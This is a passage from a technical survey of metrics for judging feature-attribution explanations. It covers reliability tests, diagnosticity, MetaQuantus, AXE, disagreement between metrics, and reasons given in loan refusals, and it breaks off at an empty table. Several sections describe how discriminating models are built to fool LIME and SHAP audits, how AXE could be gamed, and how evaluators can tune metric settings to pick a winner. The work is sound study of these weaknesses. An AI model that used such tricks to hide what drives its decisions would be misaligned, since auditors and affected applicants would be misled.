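Alpha can be low even when a metric usually ranks methods in the same order. Suppose there are only two attribution methods and many images, and the metric ranks the same method first on a share p of the images. The rankings for two randomly chosen images then differ with probability 2p(1 − p), compared with 1/2 by chance, so α = (2p − 1)². If p is 75%, alpha is only 0.25. Tomsett and colleagues note that researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable, and in this example p must be about 90% for alpha to reach 0.65.

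Their experiment used one convolutional network, which classified 86% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They compared four attribution methods: the gradient, gradient × input, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the score back through the network. An edge detector that doesn't use the network served as a control. The metrics were the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), with the most or the least relevant pixels replaced first, and the single-pixel correlation, which is the correlation between a pixel's attribution and the drop in the score when only that pixel changes. They computed two versions of each metric, one replacing pixels with the dataset's mean colour and one with random colours.

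The table gives alpha over all 10,000 test images, with up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels replaced for AOPC.

| Metric | Mean colour | Random colour | Mean colour, no edge detector | Random colour, no edge detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

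No value comes near 0.65. Replacing fewer pixels usually lowered alpha further.

The average scores over all images were also unstable. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient × input scored best if the replacement was the mean colour, and SHAP scored best if it was random. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the order was roughly reversed, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scoring best and gradient × input worst. The single-pixel correlation was close to zero for every method.

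Inter-method reliability depended on the metric. The average correlation between methods was 0.47 to 0.67 for the most-relevant-first test, but only 0.13 to 0.18 for the single-pixel correlation, leaving out the edge detector.

As a measure of internal consistency, the correlation between the most-relevant-first area and the single-pixel correlation ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the gradient. The two AOPC tests correlated at 0.77 for SHAP and 0.11 for the edge detector. A large area is good in one test and bad in the other, so if Tomsett and colleagues used the raw areas, as seems likely, the 0.77 means that SHAP tends to do well on one test for the same images on which it does poorly on the other.

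This pattern could arise because the network reacts more strongly to any deletion on some inputs than on others. In the three-feature model, the ranking 1, 2, 3 has an area of 3.25 with the most relevant feature first and 2.25 with the least relevant first. If all the scores were twice as large on another input, the areas would be 6.5 and 4.5. The explanation would then look better on one test and worse on the other, although the ranking is equally good for both inputs.

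Tomsett and colleagues warn that their results illustrate what can go wrong with one model and one task, and do not show that these metrics are unreliable everywhere. A valid metric can also get a low alpha. If gradient × input is more faithful on half the images and SHAP on the other half, a perfect metric will rank them differently from image to image and get an alpha of about 0. However, a valid metric must give the same heatmap the same score when the measurement is repeated. Tomsett and colleagues did not test this because their network and attribution methods are deterministic, but the random colours could still change the score.

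### More metrics and more datasets

Gevaert and colleagues extended this analysis to eight image datasets and 14 attribution methods. Most metrics again had low alpha values and correlated weakly with one another, and the most consistent correctness metric varied between datasets.

The two exceptions with high alpha values were max-sensitivity and impact coverage. Max-sensitivity measures stability and gives a perfect score to an attribution that never changes. Impact coverage pastes a patch onto the image to change the prediction and measures the overlap between the patch and the top-ranked pixels. Gevaert and colleagues point out that such patches have strong contrasts, so a method that only finds high-contrast areas should also do well.

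Their results look more favourable than those of Tomsett and colleagues on two points. They found strong negative correlations between the most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first versions of a test, which means the two versions agree under their scoring. They also found that versions of one metric with different fillings correlated at 0.54 to 0.92 on ImageNet, so they recommend choosing one sensible filling instead of measuring with many.

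That recommendation goes too far if the aim is to rank attribution methods, because the correlations compare scores across images for one method at a time. Suppose switching to a random filling raises every SHAP score by 0.1 and leaves every gradient × input score unchanged. The scores under the two fillings then correlate perfectly for each method, but SHAP may now rank above gradient × input. Tomsett and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.77 between their two fillings, and the best-scoring method still changed with the filling.

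Gevaert and colleagues also came close to the missing test-retest check by repeating one measurement. They computed sensitivity-n 100 times on each of 256 images per dataset, with new random sets of pixels each time. On the larger photographs, much more of the variation was noise when they deleted random pixels than when they deleted whole segments of the image. For someone who wants to use sensitivity-n on photographs, this is more useful than alpha, because it identifies a fault, the noise, and a remedy, deleting segments instead of pixels.

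### A reliable metric that measures the wrong thing

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied the psychometric checks to localisation. They built mosaics of four photographs, two from a target class and two from other classes. Positive attribution on the target photographs counts as a true positive (tp) and positive attribution elsewhere as a false positive (fp). Negative attribution is a false negative (fn) on the target photographs and a true negative (tn) elsewhere. The usual measures for classifiers follow:

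precision = tp/(tp + fp), sensitivity = tp/(tp + fn), specificity = tn/(tn + fp).

The table gives alpha for ResNet-50 and the four attribution methods that produce negative values.

| Mosaics | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tabby cats and sports cars | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Two similar breeds of mountain dog | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

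Fresz and colleagues conclude that their metrics are reliable in most cases. But the two highest values in the table are for the dogs. They had chosen dogs because they expected that the network would confuse the breeds and that the scores would be nearly random.

The balance between positive and negative values probably explains this. B-cos, a network design with built-in attributions, produced hardly any negative values, while integrated gradients produced about as many negative values as positive ones. Suppose a method ignores the content of the mosaic and makes the same share q of its attribution positive in every part of it. Its sensitivity is then q and its specificity 1 − q on every mosaic. If the methods differ only in q, their ranking is the same on every mosaic and alpha is 1, even though the metric has measured nothing about location.

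Fresz and colleagues acknowledge that a heatmap with a single highlighted pixel could get a perfect score. They also describe a regress in which attributions are used to check models, metrics to check attributions, and reliability tests to check metrics. Because there is no ground truth at any level, they write, "the entire framework remains shaky".

### Real attributions against random ones

Researchers may know that one attribution is worse than another even when they don't know the best one. For example, the edge detector in Tomsett and colleagues' experiment does not use the network, yet it ranked first in the least-relevant-first test. That result is better evidence against the test than any alpha value.

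Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, turned this idea into a measure. They had noticed that two metrics could contradict each other completely. For one sentence from a film review, sufficiency ranked LIME last of four methods, while another metric ranked it first. They define the diagnosticity of a metric F as

D(F) = P( F rates u above v, given that u is more faithful than v ),

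where u and v are attributions of the same prediction.

Estimating this requires pairs in which u is known to be better, so the circularity returns. Chan and colleagues call this a paradox and instead use pairs in which u is very likely to be better. They take u from a real method, such as LIME, occlusion or integrated gradients, and create v by giving every word a random number between 0 and 1. They prove that if u is better with probability at least 1 − ε, the estimate is off by at most ε.

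They drew 8,000 pairs for each of two models on each of three text datasets. The table shows each metric's average diagnosticity and the average number of model runs it requires.

| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (does the probability rise as more important words are added?) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
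| Single-word correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of top words to remove before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Does removing the top word change the class? | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have high diagnosticity and need few runs. The metric in the last row scores only 8.1% because a tie counts as a failure, and most pairs tie since removing one word rarely changes the class. The low score doesn't mean that the metric favours random attributions.

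Ties also limit the diagnosticity of good metrics. In the three-feature model, a third of all random rankings put feature 1 first, as the Shapley values do. These rankings are as good as the Shapley ranking because features 2 and 3 are interchangeable, so no ranking test can exceed a diagnosticity of 2/3.

The bound of ε covers pairs in which the random attribution happens to be better, but not the difference between pairs that include a random attribution and the pairs that matter in practice. A researcher choosing between LIME and integrated gradients already knows that both are better than random numbers. A metric could reliably distinguish real attributions from random numbers and still be useless for that choice. The zero-counting metric, modified to count values below 0.1, may be an example. Only about a tenth of random values fall below 0.1, so if real attributions usually give most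 words in a long review a value near zero, this metric gets a diagnosticity close to 100% without running the model.

The assumption that real methods beat random numbers can also fail. If a method is no better than random for some model, a metric that correctly scores it no higher than random will have lower diagnosticity as a result.

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) used diagnosticity to argue for Soft-NC and Soft-NS, which remove words with a probability that depends on their attribution. Soft-NC scored 0.529, against 0.394 for ordinary normalised comprehensiveness, and Soft-NS scored 0.462, against 0.349 for normalised sufficiency. However, three of the four values are below one half, and comprehensiveness scored far lower than in Chan and colleagues' experiments. The comparison also did not reveal the bias in favour of random attributions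 that Huang and Chan later found in Soft-NS.

Stronger evidence about a metric requires better grounds for judging one explanation worse than another. Chan and colleagues suggest using a transparent model, such as a linear regression. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to natural-language explanations and edits the model itself. Both approaches give up some of the independence from ground truth that made diagnosticity attractive.

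### Small and large disturbances

Hedström, Bommer and their co-authors propose the MetaQuantus framework, which needs no pairs. It disturbs the input or the network's weights, then recomputes the attribution and its score. If the metric is good, the score should hardly change after a small disturbance that leaves the predicted class the same, but should change a lot after a large one that alters the class. To disturb the weights, for example, the framework multiplies each one by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.001 for a small disturbance or 2 for a large one.

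Four numbers between 0 and 1 describe the reaction:

- Stable scores: the average p-value of a Wilcoxon test that compares the scores before and after a small disturbance. A high p-value means the test found no systematic difference.
- Changed scores: 1 minus the same p-value for a large disturbance.
- Stable ranks: the share of cases in which an attribution method keeps its rank after a small disturbance.
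- Worse scores: the share of cases in which a large disturbance makes the score worse.

Their average is the meta-consistency score. Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics on ImageNet with three attribution methods. The first three rows below show some of their results, averaged over disturbances of the input and the weights. The last two rows give calculations for two useless metrics.

| Metric | Stable scores | Changed scores | Stable ranks | Worse scores | Average |
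| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel-flipping (a deletion test) | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Sparseness | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Random numbers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Model's confidence plus a fixed bonus per method | about 0.5 | about 1 | 1 | about 1 | about 0.9 |

Of the ten metrics, pixel-flipping had the highest average and faithfulness correlation the lowest. Faithfulness correlation was almost indistinguishable from a metric that returns random numbers. For such a metric, p-values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, and each of three methods has a one-in-three chance of keeping its rank. This agrees with the earlier finding that faithfulness correlation can be nearly pure noise on large images when the evaluator samples few deletions. The framework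 succeeds in exposing this kind of metric.

Hedström and colleagues treat 1 as the ideal for every component, but a p-value can't average 1 unless the scores hardly move. Even a good metric will get about 0.5 for stable scores if small disturbances shift its values slightly and at random. The pointing game got 0.87 in one test, probably because small disturbances usually don't turn a hit into a miss.

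A high average is much weaker evidence than a low one. Sparseness measures only how concentrated an attribution is, yet it has a higher average than faithfulness correlation. Hedström and colleagues compare metrics within a category, so they would not use sparseness to judge faithfulness, but the score itself does not rule out that use.

The metric in the last row doesn't use the attribution. It takes the model's probability for the originally predicted class and adds a tiny fixed bonus for each attribution method, for example in alphabetical order of the methods' names. The bonus keeps the methods' ranks constant, and a disturbance that changes the predicted class almost always lowers the probability of the original one. This metric would score better than all ten real ones, even though it is worthless as a measure of attribution quality.

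MetaQuantus can also penalize a metric for giving a correct score. For the linear model 3·z₁ + 2·z₂ at (1,1), gradient × input gives the exact contributions (3,2) and has an infidelity of zero. If randomizing the weights changes the model to −z₁ + 4·z₂, gradient × input gives (−1,4), which is also exact, so infidelity is still zero. The score should not change, because the explanation is as faithful as before, but MetaQuantus counts the unchanged score as a failure.

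### AXE: predicting the output from the top features

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* tries to avoid the circle by defining quality differently. It proposes three principles for a metric:

- Local contextualisation: the metric should not always favour the same explanation when the input changes.
- Model relativism: it should not always favour the same explanation when the model changes.
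- On-manifold evaluation: the score should not depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike the real data.

The paper's own metric, AXE, is meant to satisfy all three. It rewards an explanation if the features it ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output. For each input x in a dataset, the evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Take the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring signs.
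2. Find the k other inputs that are closest to x on those features alone.
3. Predict the class that the model gave to most of these neighbours.
4. Check whether this matches the model's prediction for x.

AXE is the share of inputs for which the class predicted from the neighbours matches the model's output. Unlike a deletion test, it doesn't require altering the inputs. For the classifier that outputs 1 whenever x₁ is positive and ignores x₂, neighbours chosen by x₁ nearly all have the same class as the input, so AXE is about 1. Neighbours chosen by x₂ are evenly split between the two classes, so AXE is about 0.5.

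The main experiment uses an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2019. The attacked models discriminate by race or gender on realistic inputs but use a harmless "foil" feature on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. LIME or SHAP then reports the foil as the most important feature. The paper tested ten such models on three datasets from lending and criminal justice. AXE always scored explanations that named the protected feature (0.955 to 1.000) higher than those that named a foil (0.680 to 0.765). The prediction gap on important features (PGI) failed for three models and the gap on unimportant features (PGU) for seven, a combined error rate of 50%.

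PGI and PGU worked as defined. They measure how the model responds to artificial inputs, and the attacked model does use the foil on many of those inputs. Their result is an error only if one accepts the principle of on-manifold evaluation. An auditor looking for discrimination against real applicants will accept it, and AXE is clearly better for that purpose.

### Does AXE do without a ground truth?

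The experiment used to test AXE relies on ground truth: the correct explanation is known because the attacked models were built to use the protected feature. The experiment therefore validates AXE only for models whose decisions depend on a single feature.

Like infidelity, AXE has its own ideal explanation, which is the set of features from which the model's outputs are easiest to predict in the data. These may not be the features the model uses.

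In the earlier example, where a lender's data contains a postcode and an exact duplicate of it, AXE gives an explanation the same score whichever of the two it names, even if the model uses only one. Testing the model on inputs where the two differ could show which one it uses, but the third principle rules out such inputs.

Suppressor variables cause the opposite error. In the earlier example, X₁ = Y − X₂. Suppose Y has variance 1, X₂ has variance 4, and the model outputs "yes" if x₁ + x₂ is positive. With n = 1, the best possible prediction of the model's output is right about 65% of the time from X₁ alone and 50% from X₂ alone. AXE therefore treats X₂ like a feature the model ignores, although changing either input by the same amount has the same effect on the sum.

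A deceiver who knows about AXE could also defeat it. If both classes are equally common, the neighbours on an irrelevant feature give the right answer half the time. With ten independent irrelevant features, the probability that at least one gives the right answer for a given applicant is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%. An explanation method that named such a feature for each applicant would get an almost perfect AXE score without naming any feature the model uses. The attack in the experiment targeted LIME and SHAP, so AXE's perfect record is little evidence that it would withstand an attack aimed at AXE.

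Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, apply the same principles to models that make similar predictions. They argue that a metric should favour different explanations for two such models if they work differently inside, and the same explanation if they differ only on unrealistic inputs. The paper repeats the results for the ten attacked models and adds an argument against metrics that compare an explanation with a linear model's coefficients. For example, a metric based on ranks favours the same explanation for a model with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 and one with 0.5 and 0.3, because both models rank the features in the same order.

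AXE has a similar limitation because it uses only the dataset and the model's predictions. If two models agree on every input in the dataset, any explanation gets the same AXE for both, even if one model uses the postcode and the other uses its duplicate. Rawal and colleagues can separate models whose predictions differ somewhere in the data, but comparing the predictions directly would already show that those models differ.

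### Choosing the settings that win

All these checks assume an honest evaluator. Most metrics have settings, such as the filling, the number of deleted features or the noise radius, and trying every combination is rarely feasible, so researchers tend to copy settings from similar studies. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, describe an attack that exploits this freedom, in which someone makes innocent-looking changes to the settings until they get the results they want. They report large changes in the outcome across several datasets, models and attribution methods.

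As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking attribution methods across many settings. One simple way is to average the ranks, so that no single setting decides the result. In the earlier infidelity example, each of the three deletion sizes had a different winner. The Shapley values (3,1,1) have the best average rank, 1.67, followed by (4,1,1) with 2 and occlusion's (3,2,2) with 2.33. But the result still depends on which settings are included. If the list contained four near-identical versions of the single-feature test, which favours occlusion, occlusion would win with an average rank of 1.67, against 1.83 for the Shapley values. Averaging makes manipulation harder to carry out and easier to spot, provided the evaluators publish the list of settings, ideally before they run the comparison.

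## Why do metrics of the same property disagree, and how can one choose between them?

Averaging an attribution method's rank over many settings is useful only if the settings all measure something the user wants to know. Shanklin and colleagues argue that metrics of "faithfulness" test different claims about a model. Two such metrics can therefore disagree even if both work perfectly, and the user has to decide which claim matters.

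### One prediction, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, they rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders, not counting ties.

Their example has four binary features, all present in the input and all absent in the baseline. These are the model's scores for the inputs that matter here:

| Features present | All | 2,3,4 | 1,3,4 | 1,2,4 | 1,2,3 | 1,2 | 2,3 | 3,4 | 1,4 |
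| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 20 | 8 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

They compare three attributions. Infidelity uses single-feature deletions, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each attribution's top two features.

| Attribution | Top two | Infidelity ↓ | Sufficiency ↓ | Comprehensiveness ↑ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (12,3,2,1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
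| (2,4,3,1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2,1,4,3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric ranks a different attribution first. The attribution (12,3,2,1) matches the four single-feature drops exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But it has the worst sufficiency, because its top two features, 1 and 2, together score only 1 point without the others. The attribution (2,1,4,3) has the best comprehensiveness for the same reason, since deleting its top two features, 3 and 4, leaves only features 1 and 2. Adding a feature never lowers the score in this model, so the reversals in ranking don't depend on features that work against each other.

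Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree here only because the features interact, but infidelity and comprehensiveness can disagree even without interactions. For s(z) = 3·z₁ + 2·z₂ at (1,1), the attribution (2.4, 2.6) is much closer than (10, 0) to the real drops of 3 and 2, with an infidelity of 0.36 compared with 26.5. But it ranks feature 2 first, so if the explanation may select only one feature, its comprehensiveness is 2, compared with 3 for (10, 0).

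One case is enough to establish rank non-equivalence, so the result doesn't show how often metrics disagree in practice. Two versions of the same metric can also be rank-non-equivalent. In the earlier three-feature model, infidelity ranks (3,2,2) above (4,1,1) when the evaluator deletes single features, but below it when the evaluator deletes pairs. A reader therefore can't tell from a metric's name which explanations it will rank higher.

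### A common form for eight metrics

To locate the differences, Shanklin and colleagues write each metric as a combination of three choices, which they call a faithfulness functional:

Faith(e) = A_{x̃∼ν} [ ℓ(x̃) ].

Here e is the explanation and ν is the distribution of comparison inputs x̃, the altered inputs on which the evaluator runs the model. The assessment ℓ turns the model's response to each comparison input into a number (or a pair of numbers), and A combines the assessments into one score. Higher scores are better, so metrics for which lower is better get a minus sign.

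Four conditions keep the choices separate. The evaluator must not use the model's responses to pick the comparisons. The assessment may depend on the model only through the model's scores at x and x̃. Raising one numerical assessment must never lower the combined score. The explanation must affect the comparisons, the assessments or both. Rewriting a metric in this form may rescale or shift its values, but must not change how it ranks explanations.

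| Group | Metric | Comparison inputs | Assessment | Combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correspondence | Infidelity | x − I, for random perturbations I | Minus the squared error of the predicted drop | Mean |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | n random features deleted | The drop, paired with the sum of the deleted features' attributions | Correlation |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Selected features deleted | s(x) − s(x̃) | Mean of one value |
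| Dependence | AOPC | Top k regions replaced, for several k | s(x) − s(x̃) | Mean |
| Dependence | PGI | Top k features perturbed, for several k | Size of the change in score | Mean |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | Only the selected features kept | s(x̃) − s(x) | Mean of one value |
| Retained support and invariance | Insertion | Top k pixels restored to a blurred image, for several k | s(x̃) | Weighted mean |
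| Retained support and invariance | PGU | All but the top k features perturbed, for several k | Minus the size of the change in score | Mean |

Each group of metrics tests a different claim about an attribution. Correspondence metrics measure how well its values predict changes in the model's score. Dependence metrics test whether disturbing the highlighted features changes that score. The last group tests whether those features alone can keep the score high, or whether the score stays the same when the other features change.

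The table also shows that some metrics differ only slightly. Comprehensiveness and AOPC measure the model's response in the same way and differ only in the comparisons they make. PGI alters the features differently from AOPC and ignores the direction of the change in the model's output.

Retraining tests such as ROAR don't fit this form, because the functional describes how one fixed model responds to different inputs, and ROAR trains new models. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave out tests that alter the model, including the randomisation tests.

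Fitting the form is not evidence that a metric is good. Comprehensiveness with its sign reversed satisfies all four conditions, yet it would reward explanations for naming features the model ignores. The form makes a metric's choices visible, but showing that they are sensible takes a separate argument.

### Rival concepts, an incomplete requirement or measurement error?

Shanklin and colleagues consider three explanations for the disagreement, taken from research on measurement in the social sciences:

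- People may hold rival concepts of faithfulness, as they do of fairness. One might call an explanation faithful if it matches the steps inside the network, and another if deleting the named features lowers the score.
- People may share one concept that is incomplete, so that different metrics complete it in different ways.
- The metrics may be imperfect measurements of one fully specified quantity, like several thermometers that give different readings.

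The right response depends on why the metrics disagree. If they reflect rival concepts of faithfulness, researchers need to debate what faithfulness means. If the cause is measurement error, they need better measurements. If the requirement is incomplete, the user has to specify which version suits their purpose.

They favour the view that the metrics disagree because the requirement is incomplete, although they accept that the possible causes can overlap. They argue against rival concepts because all eight metrics apply the same standard, which is whether a claim about the model's scores is correct. They argue against measurement error because the functional reproduces each metric's ranking exactly. The metrics therefore differ in the quantity they define, not in how accurately they compute it.

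They also argue, without relying on the table, that an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, which word lists and attributions don't do on their own. A list of selected words could mean that the prediction depends on those words or that those words are enough to produce it. An attribution could be a set of predicted score changes, a ranking, or just a way to pick the top few features. Requiring accuracy doesn't settle which of these claims the explanation makes.

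The argument against rival concepts is partly circular, because its conditions admit only metrics that judge explanations by a fixed model's scores, so the metrics were bound to share that standard. Shanklin and colleagues do limit their conclusion to the kind of metric they study. The dispute over suppressor variables looks more like a disagreement about concepts, because Haufe and colleagues object to attributions that exactly predict the effect of every deletion.

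The argument against measurement error is also weaker than it seems. The height of a mercury column and the resistance of a wire are different quantities, and instruments can record each precisely, yet both indicate temperature. Similarly, sufficiency and comprehensiveness could be exactly defined and still be imperfect indicators of a single underlying property.

The four-feature example is a better reply because every score in it is exact, so more data or better sampling would not change the result. Anyone who still blames measurement error has to say what common quantity the metrics measure and what its value is for each of the three attributions. If features 3 and 4 are necessary but not sufficient for a high score, it is hard to see what single quantity both metrics could be approximating.

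In practice, the sources of disagreement occur together. For example, when faithfulness correlation uses only a few deletions, much of its disagreement with other metrics is noise. The choice of fill for missing pixels is harder to classify because, according to Shanklin and colleagues, it could be part of the claim or part of the measurement, depending on the setting. If a lender wants to know how a refused applicant differs from an approved one, the reference values are part of the claim. But grey and blur are both imperfect ways of making a pixel absent, so when that is the only aim, the choice between them is part of the measurement.

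### No free lunch

The same problem affects attribution methods themselves. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat an attribution as a simple model g that imitates the complicated model f near the input x₀:

g* = argmin_{g∈G} E_{ξ∼Z} [ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ].

G is a class of simple models, usually linear ones. The random change ξ to the input comes from a distribution Z, which defines the neighbourhood, and ℓ measures how badly g approximates f there.

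They show that eight methods fit this description and differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss. SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to the input and matches the gradients of f and g. As the noise shrinks to zero, this becomes the plain gradient. Integrated gradients also matches gradients, but multiplies the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1. LIME and SHAP both delete random sets of features and minimise the squared error, but they weight the sets differently. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT do not fit the description.

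Their no-free-lunch theorem concerns the worst-case loss of the best simple model,

d(f, G) = min_{g∈G} max_x ℓ(f, g, x).

However well an explanation approximates f in one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest loss is at least d(f, G). This is because no simple model has a worst-case loss below d(f, G), so every explanation has at least that loss on some input, and we can choose a neighbourhood that contains this input.

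For the three-feature model s(z) = 3·z₁ + 2·z₂·z₃, the linear model w·z with the smallest worst-case error has weights (3, 2/3, 2/3). Its prediction is off by 2/3 whenever feature 2, feature 3 or both are present. The Shapley values (3, 1, 1) are exact when features 2 and 3 are both present or both absent, but off by 1 when only one of them is present.

The theorem implies little about neighbourhoods that people would actually choose, because the bad input can be anywhere, even far from all real data. The earlier infidelity results are more worrying in practice, because the best-scoring method changed between equally reasonable sets of deletions.

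Han and colleagues conclude that there is no point in looking for the best explanation until someone specifies a neighbourhood, after which the best explanation follows from the definition. This agrees with Shanklin and colleagues, whose comparisons and assessments play a similar role to the neighbourhood and the loss. But the functional also covers metrics that use only a ranking or a list of features, neither of which gives a numerical prediction to compare with f.

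Han and colleagues propose choosing between methods by "model recovery", which requires that a method be able to return f when f is itself a simple model. This check is sensible, but one still has to decide what the explanation is for. In the earlier investment example, the gradient recovers the model's coefficients exactly but doesn't show where the capital came from.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much an explanation adds to what the user already knows about the model. Common explanations are uninformative if the user can assume little about the model, but become informative if the user can assume that it is simple or robust. The same limit applies to a metric's score, which reveals little about input changes that the evaluator did not test.

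### Disagreement in published comparisons

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared three metrics on one synthetic and four public tabular datasets. For each dataset they explained a neural network with three attribution methods and four baselines, repeated everything three times and added random explanations, for a total of 39 sets of explanations. The metrics were:

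- PGI;
- ablation, which perturbs features in order of attribution and measures the loss of the model's performance;
- bottleneck distance, which compares the overall shape of a set of explanations with the shapes of the other sets and prefers the most typical one.

They found little consensus among the rankings and called the result a wake-up call for the field. Their list of the top three explanations is more encouraging, because PGI and ablation gave the same three, in the same order, on all five datasets. Bottleneck distance gave a different top three from theirs each time, although there was some overlap.

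Bottleneck distance doesn't belong in a comparison of faithfulness metrics because it doesn't test any claim about how the model responds. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that it has no standard for a good explanation and will probably select a poor one if most of the candidates are poor. The disagreement between PGI and ablation further down the rankings is better evidence of a real problem.

They also tested the metrics on explanations of known quality. They started with correct explanations of a logistic regression and shuffled a growing share of them among the inputs, so that more and more inputs had the wrong explanation. A good metric's score should worsen steadily as that share grows, but only ablation's did. Bottleneck distance barely changed until they had shuffled more than half of the explanations, and PGI did not worsen steadily.

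The winner also depended on PGI's own settings. On a spam dataset with 57 features, Barr and colleagues compared baselines for integrated gradients while varying k, the number of features that PGI perturbs. One baseline scored best for k up to 11, another from 12 to 41, and a third above 41. They note that there is no theoretical reason to prefer any value of k. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) similarly argues that insertion and deletion rankings depend heavily on what replaces the missing features.

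Several newer image explanation methods replace the straight line of integrated gradients with a curved path through images from a generative model, in the hope of avoiding unrealistic inputs. In a larger comparison, Kavak and Wachinger (2026, *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*) tested the curved path against a straight line between the same two endpoints. Both attributions add up to the same total, so the path can change only how that total is divided among the features, and only if the features interact.

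These results are for one network, a vision transformer called PVT-v2-B2. PixelDiT and the diffusion model are image generators. Higher scores are better on both metrics.

| Dataset and generator | Metric | Curved path | Straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, diffusion model | Insertion | 0.432 | 0.447 |
| ImageNet, diffusion model | Top-k intersection | 0.733 | 0.700 |
| Oxford Pets, PixelDiT | Insertion | 0.665 | 0.656 |
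| Oxford Pets, PixelDiT | Top-k intersection | 0.674 | 0.682 |

On ImageNet, the curved path scores better on top-k intersection because it puts more of its top pixels on the object, while the straight line scores better on insertion because its top pixels restore the prediction sooner. In the other case, both results are reversed. All four differences remain significant after correction for multiple tests, so sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. The results don't contradict each other, because insertion measures faithfulness and top-k intersection measures localisation.

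Faithfulness metrics also disagreed with each other. On Oxford Pets with the diffusion model, the straight line scored better than the curved path on deletion, insertion, faithfulness correlation and a related linear correlation. But the curved path scored better on monotonicity correlation, which compares ranks across groups of pixels, by 0.231 to 0.213. This difference was also significant, though small.

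A user doesn't have to choose between metrics if one attribution wins on every metric they could reasonably defend. Kavak and Wachinger found that, among the methods they tested on both of their networks, averaging integrated gradients over 16 random-noise baselines with straight-line paths came first on seven of their nine metrics and second on the other two. It also needed 16 times as many steps as a single path. Even when metrics agree, they can share a flaw. All five faithfulness metrics in this comparison replaced missing pixels with the average colour, so another fill could change the result.

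### Choosing the reasons for a refused loan

When metrics disagree, Shanklin and colleagues recommend justifying the choice of metric by what the explanation is about, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves. As an example, they work through the notices that US lenders must send to applicants they refuse.

The official interpretation of the rules requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The notices are meant to make lenders less likely to discriminate, because they have to explain themselves, and to help applicants learn where they fell short or spot errors in their records. In 2025 the federal consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on how the duty to give reasons applies to complex algorithms, but the duty remains.

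Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons given in the notice, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure combines related features into factors, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant's score with that of an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference among the factors. The notice lists the k factors with the largest values.

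Shanklin and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to maximising a version of faithfulness correlation. Let N be the set of k factors named in the notice, and let D be a random set of factors, drawn with the Shapley weights, that the evaluator sets to their reference values. The score of the notice is

corr_D ( s(x) − s(x_∖D), (number of factors in both N and D) / k ),

where s is the log-odds of default, so a higher score counts against the applicant. The bank did not present its procedure as a metric, but the formula shows what the procedure treats as a good notice.

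A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the natural reference profile is someone who just qualified. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. Applicants can also learn from this comparison what they need to change. The bank's procedure allows this reference, but its published example uses a very favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every feature.

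The choice of reference could change the reasons given. Suppose an applicant uses 30% of the available credit, borderline approved applicants use 35%, and the favourable profile uses 10%. Compared with the favourable profile, the applicant's credit use counts against them, even though it is lower than that of borderline applicants who were approved. Still, the rules don't require a comparison with borderline applicants or any other single method, and the other official example uses the average of all applicants.

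How to treat interactions is harder to settle. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are.

| Factor | Shapley value | Drop if the applicant corrects only this factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
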